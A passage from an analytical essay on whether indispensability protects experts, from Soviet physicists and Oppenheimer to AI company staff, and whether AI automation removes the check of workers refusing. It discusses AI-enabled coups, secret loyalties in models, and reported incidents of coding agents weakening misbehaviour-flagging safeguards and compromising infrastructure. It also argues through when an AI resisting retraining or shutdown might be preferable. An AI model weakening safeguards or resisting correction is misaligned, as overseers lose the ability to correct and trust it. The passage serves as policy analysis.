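One explanation for Oppenheimer's loss of clearance is that the rules had changed. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1954), Groves said that he would not clear Oppenheimer now, because he read the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as leaving no room for usefulness: "I don't care how important the man is". The letter of charges, *K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer* (Nichols 1953), also cited a stricter presidential order from April 1953. If Groves was right, Oppenheimer would have lost his clearance even if he had been indispensable. Yet the Commission had cleared him under the same Act in 1947, when it already knew about most of the associations later cited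 against him. Some of the 1954 commissioners also considered his usefulness. Campbell counted it against him, while Smyth (1954), the lone dissenter, wanted to balance his possible services to the country against the risk, in the same *Decision and Opinions*.

Another explanation for Oppenheimer's loss of his security clearance is his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 a committee he chaired advised against a crash programme to build one. The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) denied that his opinions on this had mattered. It cited "fundamental defects" in his character, chiefly lies to security officers, and his continuing contact with Communists. But *Oppenheimer wrongly stripped of security clearance, U.S. says* (2022) reports that Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, who cancelled the decision in 2022, concluded that the Commission's leaders had wanted to discredit him in public debates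 over nuclear weapons. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Oppenheimer's security clearance* also lists his opposition to the hydrogen bomb among the real reasons.

Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman in 1954, also had a personal quarrel with Oppenheimer. Strauss had lobbied hard for the hydrogen bomb and, according to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, felt that Oppenheimer had publicly humiliated him by mocking his concerns in testimony. Smyth wrote that "powerful personal enemies" had helped with the investigation.

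Oppenheimer's contract was due to expire on 30 June 1954, and the Commission announced its decision on 29 June. If it had only wanted to get rid of a consultant it no longer needed, it could have waited a day. Zuckert (1954), in the same *Decision and Opinions*, considered letting the contract expire and rejected the idea, because scientists and other agencies would go on consulting Oppenheimer as long as he had his clearance. A White House advisory committee had just written that his counsel would be "of critical importance" to a study it was planning. Part of the government still wanted his advice, and this gave the people who distrusted it a reason to act, since they could not stop others from asking for it while he had his clearance.

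Oppenheimer's enemies had a motive to attack him by 1950 at the latest. Acting on it would have harmed the weapons programme more during the war than in 1954, when the programme had other able people and lost little by excluding him. His declining usefulness probably did not cause the attack, but it removed the best argument against it. He kept his liberty and his post as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, neither of which depended on the Atomic Energy Commission.

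### What the cases can show

| Case | Did the state need them? | Did those in power think so? | Could others do the work? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kharkov physicists, 1937 | yes, as it turned out | only in part | not easily | at least five killed |
| Oil geologists, 1936–37 | yes | yes | some of it | widespread arrests |
| Tupolev and Korolev, 1937–44 | yes | Tupolev yes, Korolev only later | not easily | prison, then design work under guard |
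| Geneticists, 1948 | yes | no | Stalin thought Lysenko could | lost posts, teaching and research |
| Comparative linguists, 1948–50 | hardly | no | Marr's school claimed to | forced to recant, then rescued |
| Resonance chemists, 1949–51 | as chemists, yes | probably | yes | minor losses |
| Cybernetics, 1950s | yes, for computing | they wanted the machines | no | denounced, then accepted |
| Heisenberg, 1937–38 | mainly as a teacher | Himmler did | not easily | cleared, but lost the Munich chair |
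| Oppenheimer, 1954 | much less than in 1943 | they disagreed | mostly | lost his clearance |

The cases of the geologists and Tupolev show that being needed was not always enough to protect scientists, even when everybody knew they were needed, and the case of the linguists shows that it was not always necessary. One good counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something is always true, so it does not matter much that there are only nine cases.

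A table of individual cases can't show how much being needed helped. Suppose, to invent some figures, that it cut a scientist's chance of arrest in a bad year from 6% to 2%. That would be excellent protection, but the police would still arrest about 20 of every 1,000 needed scientists, enough to fill a much longer table than this one. The cases are also famous ones, and scientists who were shot or rescued are more likely to become famous than those who were left alone.

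The entries in the table also depend on the outcomes. Shubnikov looks indispensable partly because we know what came after him, and the main evidence that Oppenheimer was dispensable comes from Nichols, who was recommending his removal.

Comparing the same person at different times avoids some of this. Oppenheimer's pre-war friendships were the same in 1954 as in 1943, and Korolev was innocent both when he was in the gold mine and when he was put to work as a designer. Both men's treatment changed roughly according to how much someone in authority wanted their work. But other things had changed too. Between Korolev's sentence and his return from Kolyma, Beria had taken over the secret police and released some of his predecessor's prisoners. The Soviet Union was an American ally when Groves cleared Oppenheimer, but no longer was by 1954.

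## How much power staff have had in AI companies

Unlike physicists in the Soviet atomic project under Stalin, staff at AI companies can safely refuse to work, because they are free to resign and a rival will probably hire them. This could give them leverage. They have tried to influence their employers many times since 2018, but they have rarely backed a demand with a threat to withhold work.

### OpenAI, November 2023

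On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not always been candid with it. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors were responsible for checking the chief executive and had a duty to put safe and beneficial AI ahead of profit.

The staff replied with a letter asking for Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman to return and for new independent directors on the board, according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. Otherwise, they wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, where the two men were going to run a new subsidiary. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reports that about 500 people signed at first, including several executives. By the end of Monday, 747 out of 770 had signed, according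 to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four remaining directors, had helped to dismiss Altman but now signed the letter against his own board. The other three directors resisted a little longer. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and three of the four directors left the board.

The OpenAI staff letter is the clearest case of employees having leverage in an AI company. The signatories' statement, quoted by DatacenterDynamics, said Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for all OpenAI staff, so they would have risked fairly little by leaving. They could also see how many others had signed, and signing became safer as the number grew. The board could not fire a few ringleaders and carry on with the rest, and nobody could have hired 700 replacements in time.

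Nobody knows how many would have left. The threat also depended on the directors caring about losing them. The signatories complained that the board had told OpenAI's executives that the destruction of the company could be consistent with its mission. If all the directors had believed that and held to it, they could have let the staff leave.

But the staff had powerful allies. Altman wanted to return, and OpenAI's investors wanted him back, above all Microsoft, whose job offer gave the staff's threat to quit much of its force. The employees also had money at stake, because the crisis put at risk a planned sale of some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. The revolt shows that staff could defeat a board when the chief executive and the investors were on their side, but not that they could have made Altman do something he didn't want to do. They used their leverage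 to weaken the board, which was supposed to check him.

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI systems, left in May 2024 (Fortune, 2026), but this time the staff did not revolt. Leike said publicly that safety had come second to products.

### Project Maven

Google's staff had won a smaller victory five years earlier. In March 2018 they learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Gizmodo (2018) reports that nearly 4,000 employees, roughly one in twenty, signed a petition asking Google to cancel the contract immediately and adopt a policy against future military work. Several resigned, in the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision.

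The staff got part of what they had asked for on both demands. On 1 June Google's executives told them that they would not renew the contract, but they didn't cancel it. The Intercept (2018) reported that work would continue until the 18 months ran out in March 2019, and that Google had not ruled out other military contracts involving AI. Soon afterwards the company published principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

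It is harder to say how they got it. The petitioners did not threaten to stop work, but the resignations made it plausible that more people would leave, at a time when every large technology company was competing for the same researchers. Google was also getting very bad publicity. In *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, describes staff leverage as never "very direct" and says it worked by making a controversial project more trouble for the company than it was worth. Part of that trouble was the risk of losing staff, so the Maven outcome probably does reflect some staff leverage, as well as ordinary embarrassment.

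The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors. Google removed its pledge from its public website in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. The pledge had never been part of a contract with the staff, so they could enforce it only by protesting again.

### Project Nimbus

By then Google had shown that it was willing to dismiss protesters. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers under a contract called Project Nimbus. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California to demand that the company drop the contract. Google dismissed protesters and kept the contract.

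The same year, nearly 200 people at DeepMind signed a letter asking Google to drop its contracts with military organisations, TIME reported. They pointed out that such work seemed to break Google's AI rules. Google removed the relevant rule the following February and kept the contracts.

The people at the sit-ins withheld their own work from Google for a few hours. But in terms of the earlier model, others could do nearly all of that work, so dismissing them did the company little harm and warned everyone else.

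### The Pentagon contracts of 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or killing without human oversight. Staff at Google and OpenAI then wrote an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking the leaders of both companies to refuse as well. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* describes the demand. Nearly 900 people signed the letter (Fortune, 2026), but they did not threaten to do anything if their leaders ignored them.

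Both companies signed contracts with the Pentagon. At OpenAI this led to more dissent among the staff, a customer boycott of ChatGPT and the resignation of Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain some guarantee against mass domestic surveillance, though the company had published only part of the text. The staff may have helped bring about Altman's promise, but OpenAI was also losing customers, and nobody can separate the two effects.

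Google's staff got nothing comparable. When news of its deal leaked in April, close to 600 employees signed a letter asking the company to reject all classified work. They included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The number of signatories later reached about a thousand. Google signed the deal anyway and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military. Under the contract, the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this does not bind the Pentagon. Bullock also reads the contract as obliging Google to remove technical safeguards that interfere with lawful uses.

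*Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes how Turner took his case to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, while senior managers insisted that the company would not give in. He had no more success than the letter-writers. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reports that a Google director resigned over the contracts in June, and that by October the BBC had spoken to several DeepMind employees who had left or were leaving because of military work.

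A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that the staff were weaker in 2026 because layoffs had made people more cautious and managers thought AI might replace some engineers. After Maven, Google had also closed many of the mailing lists and the internal social network that employees had used to organise. A DeepMind researcher added that many colleagues did not know about the contract because the company had never clearly announced it. About one employee in 20 signed the petition in 2018, compared with about one in 200 in 2026, when Google was more than twice as large.

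But giving in to staff would also have hurt Google more in 2026 than in 2018, when it only had to let one contract lapse. In 2026 the Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered military contractors to stop using its products, and Google could fear the same treatment. Google's rivals had also accepted the Pentagon's terms, so they would have got the business if Google had refused. The staff might well have lost in 2026 even with the leverage they had in 2018.

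### The union at DeepMind

In May 2026 some of DeepMind's London staff tried to get that leverage back by forming a union. They asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, as representatives of about 1,000 people. Their demands went well beyond pay:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries
- the return of the pledge on weapons and surveillance
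- an independent body to oversee ethics
- a right for each employee to refuse work on moral grounds

Their campaign also included plans for "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini, Google's main AI model. Unlike the letters, this was an explicit threat to withhold work. It is unclear how many people would take part. The Communication Workers Union said that 98 per cent of its members at DeepMind had backed the bid for recognition, but Nolan notes that the staff as a whole had not voted.

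Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reports that Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to mediated talks. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026) reports that a union official complained that managers treated the talks as a box-ticking exercise, while Google said it had acted in good faith. The article also reports that on 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body for such disputes, to order a ballot whose result would bind the company.

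*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) argues that DeepMind could not easily replace these people, because the company worries about losing researchers, has not laid anyone off for years, and works on technology that changes so fast that newcomers would struggle to catch up. Steinhorn's informants support the union, which gives them a reason to believe this, and none of them has tested the claim with a strike. Google argues that the law obliges it to bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. If that is right, the staff could win the ballot and still have no right to negotiate over the company's dealings with the Pentagon.

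One of Steinhorn's informants, the engineer Sofia Liguori, had already tried refusing on her own. The day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. When she resigned in October, the contract was still in place. She then published DeepMind's employment terms, which barred staff for life from expressing negative opinions of the company. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind is now preparing to change that clause, even for existing contracts. Liguori had already left, so this success came from publicity and not from withholding her work.

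### Warnings about safety

Staff who fear that AI will escape human control have mostly addressed the public or the government. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which they asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. By September nearly 1,400 had signed, according to Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. They did not ask their own companies to stop anything or threaten to stop work themselves. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so the statement can hardly count as pressure on company leaders.

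Researchers' concern may have had some effect. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training while they investigated incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions during security tests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, attributes the pauses partly to growing concern among researchers. But the incidents themselves were an obvious reason to pause, and on 28 August OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than any it had released.

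In September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Two Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with parts of what he said, whereas the theorists at Sarov could speak this freely only among themselves. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

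Coxon's resignation got a great deal of attention, and *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in the following days. But he had made no demand that Anthropic could meet to keep him, and losing one researcher was not going to delay its next model, so if he changed anything, he did it by persuading people.

### Which episodes show leverage

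| Episode | Staff involved | Threat to withhold work | Result | Leverage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | nearly 4,000 | none stated, but several resigned | Google let the contract lapse and made a pledge, which it dropped in 2025 | probably some |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 747 of 770 | to leave for Microsoft | Altman returned and most of the board left | yes |
| Project Nimbus, 2024 | nearly 200 signed a letter; others held sit-ins | brief sit-ins | Google kept the contract and dismissed protesters | no |
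| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | nearly 900 | none | both companies signed with the Pentagon; OpenAI promised changes | little, if any |
| Google's Pentagon contract, 2026 | about 1,000 | none in the letter | Google signed | no |
| DeepMind union, 2026 | about 1,000 to be represented | research strikes | undecided | untested |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | 1,171, later nearly 1,400 | none | perhaps some influence on training pauses | no |

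Newspapers report open letters and public resignations, so the table leaves out anything staff won in private. A senior researcher who tells her manager that she will leave unless her team gets more computers may well get them. Such bargains could be common, and they would fully count as leverage. They are more likely to concern pay and research than Pentagon contracts, because a company can give one researcher more computers without changing its business.

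### Why freedom to leave is not enough

Unlike Kapitza and Sakharov, staff at AI companies can leave for a competitor. Leike, for example, left OpenAI for Anthropic. British law also helps staff to organise. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that a new law gives unions a right to enter workplaces, and that Google has agreed to let one recruit in its London offices.

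But someone who leaves one AI company for another is usually still doing the kind of work that worried them. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2026 and concluded within four months that neither company was acting responsibly. When people leave, a company also loses those most likely to object, as Hirschman warned. If Google loses its critics of military work one at a time, the next letter will have fewer signatures.

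AI companies pay their staff partly in shares that employees earn gradually by staying, which makes leaving more expensive. If an engineer due to receive shares worth $1 million a year resigns two years early on a point of principle, she gives up $2 million, and the company can offer the same shares to her replacement. In September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was planning its own sale, so some employees had far more than $2 million to lose. Shares also give staff a reason to want what investors want. In 2023 that helped to unite OpenAI's employees behind Altman, but it would discourage a strike that threatened the share price.

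Companies can also use shares to buy silence. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary on New York Magazine's interviews with eight former employees of AI companies, notes that people who leave may have to promise not to criticise the company in order to keep shares they have already earned. Someone who accepts such terms can't easily warn the public or help former colleagues to organise. Secrecy about contracts also limits what staff can do, since they can't refuse to work on something they haven't heard of.

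Each person who refuses faces these losses individually, while the company usually loses little until many people refuse at once. At OpenAI in 2023, Microsoft's offer removed most of the personal risk. A rival is unlikely to make such an offer to people who want the whole industry to slow down.

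## What changes when AI can do the staff's work

In 2023 OpenAI's board gave in to the staff partly because nobody could have hired 700 replacements in time. AI companies are now building systems to do the same kind of work, and once a system is good enough, a company can run thousands of copies of it. Several writers fear that this would remove an old limit on what leaders can do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

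1. Leaders need many people's cooperation to do anything large.
2. Because leaders need them, those people can refuse, and if enough of them refuse, the leaders have to stop.
3. AI systems will be able to do these people's work.
4. AI systems will not refuse.
5. So leaders will be able to do things that people could once have stopped.

Stalin's physicists fit this argument badly. They couldn't safely refuse even in the years when the state needed them, so if AI had been able to do their work, they would have lost the state's leniency but had no veto to lose. Staff at AI companies can refuse, but refusing has clearly worked only once since 2018. So in ordinary times, the check that AI is supposed to remove has been fairly weak.

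The protection that comes from being indispensable can be much stronger in a crisis. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers were unwilling, the assault never came, and the coup collapsed the next day. The plotters needed those particular men within hours, and the men could see that the plotters might soon be unable to punish anybody, a situation Stalin's physicists were never in.

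### Three versions of the argument

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry that a few people, such as the heads of an AI company or a government, could use AI to seize a country. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone could train a secret loyalty into systems that others, such as the army, then rely on. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, persuade and break into computers far better than its opponents. Replacing staff is central only to the first danger, but it makes the others easier because fewer people are around to notice.

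Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, start from the "resource curse", in which a government funded by oil has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them than one funded by their taxes. They expect AI to have the same effect on any state or company that can earn its income without people. In Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), Drago discusses "pyramid replacement", in which a firm replaces its most junior staff first and then works upwards. If AI companies follow that order, the last people left will be senior staff, who usually own the most shares and have the most in common with the leadership.

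*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. As AI takes over these roles one at a time, people have less and less influence, even if each change looks sensible and no one intends the result. In an AI company, managers might gradually stop asking the staff what they think because the answer no longer affects the schedule.

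In the terms used for the physicists, Drago and Laine mostly describe a loss of forbearance, since leaders would have less to lose by treating people badly. Davidson and colleagues describe a loss of the power to refuse. The difference matters for remedies, because watching a few people closely might stop a coup but would do nothing about a decline that nobody had planned.

### How much of the work AI does already

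The best-known figures come from OpenAI's report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026). OpenAI's researchers give tasks to agents, AI systems that work through many steps on their own, such as writing code, running it and fixing the errors. OpenAI estimated how often the agents finished without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August to October the estimated rate ranged by task from 25 per cent, for writing the code that runs finished models for users, to 79 per cent, for watching training runs for problems.

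Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its products as of May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers this code about as good as its engineers' own. Anthropic also tracks how much of its research and development AI performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude "led" 26 per cent of this work in August, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision.

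METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic from August to October. It looked at results instead of tasks and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

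| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: delegated tasks of 2–4 hours that agents finished unaided | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI: the same for tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
| Anthropic: research and development work led by Claude | under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Anthropic: merged code written by Claude | low single digits (February 2025) | over 80% (May 2026) |
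| Anthropic: pace of improvement on well-defined tasks | 1 (earlier trend) | 1.9 (October 2026) |

Some people's jobs have already changed. In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI described teams that held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell because agents were good at fixing these problems, and one team stopped holding the sessions. But planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities and decided whether to train or release a model. Globaia, summarising METR's findings, reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

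People may not stay ahead in ideas for long either. OpenAI researchers said people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher told interviewers they had "no confidence" that their advantage would last.

### Why 46 per cent is not the replaceability

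OpenAI's 46 per cent looks like an estimate of replaceability (*r*, the share of the staff's work that others could do), but the true value could be much lower or higher.

It could be lower because researchers choose what to delegate. Suppose they hand over 40 of every 100 tasks and keep the hardest 60. If agents finish 46 per cent of the 40, the agents have done about 18 of the 100. OpenAI also warned that the mix of delegated tasks had changed since March, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to hand over.

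The staff also notice failures, which the success rate doesn't measure. If a researcher can tell a good result from a bad one, and each attempt is independent, an agent that succeeds 46 per cent of the time will produce a good result within three attempts 84 per cent of the time. If nobody can tell, the company uses everything the agent hands in, and more than half of it is wrong. Errors also add up over a long job. An agent that gets each step right 79 per cent of the time has about a 9 per cent chance of completing ten steps without a mistake.

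Anthropic's 26 per cent is somewhat closer to *r*, because the company weights tasks by how much human time they would take. But Claude did that work under supervision and also supplied some of the ratings. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog points out a deeper problem with all such fractions: a company with AI does different work. Suppose a team works 100 hours a week and its agents add 300 hours of experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before. AI now does three-quarters of the work, but it might be unable to do any of the team's 100 hours.

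*r* could also be above 46 per cent, because a strike or a purge rarely removes everyone. In the first half of 2026, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. This means that the agents often need help, but also that one person who steps in now and then can keep several of them going. By October, The Rundown AI reports, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents at once. A few dozen people who stayed might be able to cover for many more who had walked out.

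In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40 per cent of the team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. If that answer is right, 60 people with agents get about as much done as 100 without them. Two-fifths of OpenAI's staff could then walk out, and the rest, with agents, would work at about the pace of a full staff without them. OpenAI would still be at a disadvantage, since its rivals would keep both their staff and their agents. But the question was hypothetical, and The Decoder mentions that METR has found that developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

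A company can also move its resources away from work that people won't do. In August OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power allotted to Astra in the training work that OpenAI examined fell by 59.2 per cent, but increased use on other models offset about 85 per cent of that decline. If staff refused to work on one model, their employer might likewise continue with the others.

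AI agents are also not especially cheap so far. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. OpenAI presumably pays much less than list price for its own models, and a leader who wants to avoid a strike may not care about the cost.

### Fewer people, and more valuable ones

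Partial automation can make the remaining staff more necessary. In the earlier example, losing irreplaceable specialists left the ruler worse off by 40 on average. Suppose AI raises the value of the project from 100 to 190 and can take over 30 per cent of the specialists' work. Losing them now leaves the ruler worse off by 53, so they are better protected than before. The loss falls back to 40 only when AI can do about 47 per cent of their work, and at 60 per cent it is 30. Researchers who feel more valuable every month could therefore be right and still be approaching the point where their value starts to fall.

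A small group can also act together more easily than a large one. Twenty people can find out who agrees with them by meeting in one room instead of circulating an open letter. Each member is harder to do without than in a large group.

If AI reduces the number of researchers a plan needs, the leader can choose only those willing to take part. Suppose that one researcher in ten would help with something that the rest would refuse to do. A plan that needs 500 out of 1,000 researchers fails, because only 100 are willing. If AI reduces the number needed to 20, the leader has more than enough willing researchers. The plan is also much less likely to leak. If each participant independently has a 1 per cent chance of warning somebody outside, the chance of at least one warning is over 99 per cent with 500 participants, but only about 18 per cent with 20.

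The few who remain may instead use their stronger position to ask for enormous pay, since they would be key employees of a company worth a trillion dollars or more. A leader would usually rather grant that than give up a plan.

In Egorov and Sonin's model, a dictator must choose between able aides, who can work out when to betray him, and mediocre ones. AI could offer ability without an aide's private ambitions, at least if the AI's own aims can be trusted. If they can't, the AI is a worse problem for the dictator than a disloyal aide.

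### Somebody has to check the AI

OpenAI has already had trouble with this. According to EconoTimes, it disclosed in an incident report of 20 October that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. In July it had discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The number of working weeks its researchers contributed to safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent from January to September. OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, transfers from other teams and the aftermath of the summer's incident, so automation created work for people, at least for a while.

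AI can do part of the checking. According to The Decoder, Anthropic examined past failures of its claude.ai website and found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them, leaving the rest for somebody else to find. A reviewer built from the same model that produced the work may also share its blind spots, and if that model is hiding something, the reviewer may hide it too.

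Someone planning to seize power would need people to check his AI systems even more than an ordinary manager would. He would have to be sure that the systems obeyed him rather than the engineers who had trained them or a foreign intelligence service, and that they were not pursuing aims of their own. The secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe are therefore a danger to plotters as well as to the public. The plotter could not easily ask a large independent team to check the systems, because they would find out his plan. The engineers who understand the training would then hold a good deal of power over him, much as Khariton did over Beria when Beria had to ask him whether Altshuler was needed.

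Checking the AI's work protects people only as long as they do it better than other AI systems can. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the speed-up at Anthropic from continuing over the next year. That finding is about research in general rather than oversight, but it gives no reason to expect that humans will keep doing the checking for long.

### Whether AI would refuse

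AI systems already turn down many requests every day, so the premise that they won't refuse is false in a limited way. Anthropic has tried to extend these refusals to the case that worries Davidson and colleagues. In January 2026 it published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of the character and values it wants Claude to have, which it also uses in training. Askell and colleagues accept the argument about staff, writing that people who seized power illegitimately used to need the help of many others, such as soldiers, officials and employees, and that AI could make those helpers unnecessary. They want Claude to refuse to help with such seizures, as those people could.

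*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's website, quotes the passage in which Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Anthropic writes that Claude should not help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself." To judge legitimacy, Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power openly and by a fair process, and whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold that person to account.

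If Claude reliably did this, it would have one big advantage over a human workforce, because copies of the same model would mostly give the same answer without organising. Employees who object have to find each other, agree on a demand and trust that enough colleagues will join them.

For the same reason, a thousand copies of one model are not a thousand separate checks. A wording that persuades one copy will probably persuade the others. Suppose a plan needs ten people, and each has an even chance of agreeing to it. If they decide independently, all ten will agree about once in a thousand tries. If ten copies of one model do the work instead, and the model has the same even chance of agreeing, all ten will agree about half the time.

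A leader could also divide a plan into harmless-looking parts. People fall for this too, but they talk to each other, as the theorists at Sarov did over breakfast. A copy of Claude that spends an hour writing one piece of code usually doesn't know what the other copies are doing, and the leader decides what it sees.

The larger weakness is that Anthropic wrote the rule and can change it. Lawfare points out that a political constitution limits the ruler's power to protect the ruled, and that Anthropic's document does not set out to do this. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that it is far too early to make the document hard to amend, because it is at best a second draft and will need correcting. He is surely right, but a rule that Anthropic can easily amend is poor protection against Anthropic itself. The constitution also doesn't apply to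 every model. Anthropic trains some for specialised uses that don't fully fit it, and AI companies keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which refuse very little, to test what the models could do in the wrong hands. A plotter inside the company might be able to use one of these models instead of having to persuade Claude.

### Correcting the AI, and being stopped by it

One might try to fix this by training a model so that nobody, including its developer, could remove its refusal, but that would conflict with corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to accept correction, retraining or shutdown by those responsible for it. Developers want corrigible systems because training is unreliable. A model may end up with values nobody intended, and its developers may discover this only after it is in use. They can repair it if it accepts correction. A model that resists might do so because its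 values are good and its developer's are bad, or because its own are bad, and the two cases can look the same from outside.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has seriously wrong values and a 2 per cent chance that its developer will try to seize power, and that both would be equally disastrous. A corrigible model lets the developer fix the first problem but gives no protection against the second. A model that resists correction protects against the second but prevents the developer from fixing the first, so it is the worse choice here. It becomes the better choice if people think the developer is more likely to be dangerous than the model. Nobody can measure either chance well, and the developer is not a neutral judge of the second.

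Askell and colleagues take a middle position, asking Claude to act like a conscientious objector, who may refuse to take part in something and give reasons but does not lie, sabotage the work or escape. If Anthropic's official processes were engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping, but even then it should not resist retraining or shutdown.

This lets Claude withhold its work but not protect its ability to do so, so a leader who meets a refusal can have the model retrained. He would need time, a lot of computing power, and skilled people or another AI system that would do it, and he would probably leave records. The refusal might delay him and alert somebody, which could be enough to stop him if he was in a hurry, as the plotters of 1991 were, but it would do little to stop a patient leader. The check has effectively moved from the many people who used to do the work to the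 few who can retrain the model.

A developer could instead rank human control above everything, and train its models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules. This would be a sensible defence against an AI system that pursues its own ends, and a model that won't get around rules would also be less useful to someone trying to evade the law. But "human control" can mean control by one person. A chief executive who can stop, correct and redirect every system in a company has complete control, and the staff who might have argued with him could be gone. Either approach needs some institution outside the model to limit the people who control it.

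### Whistleblowers

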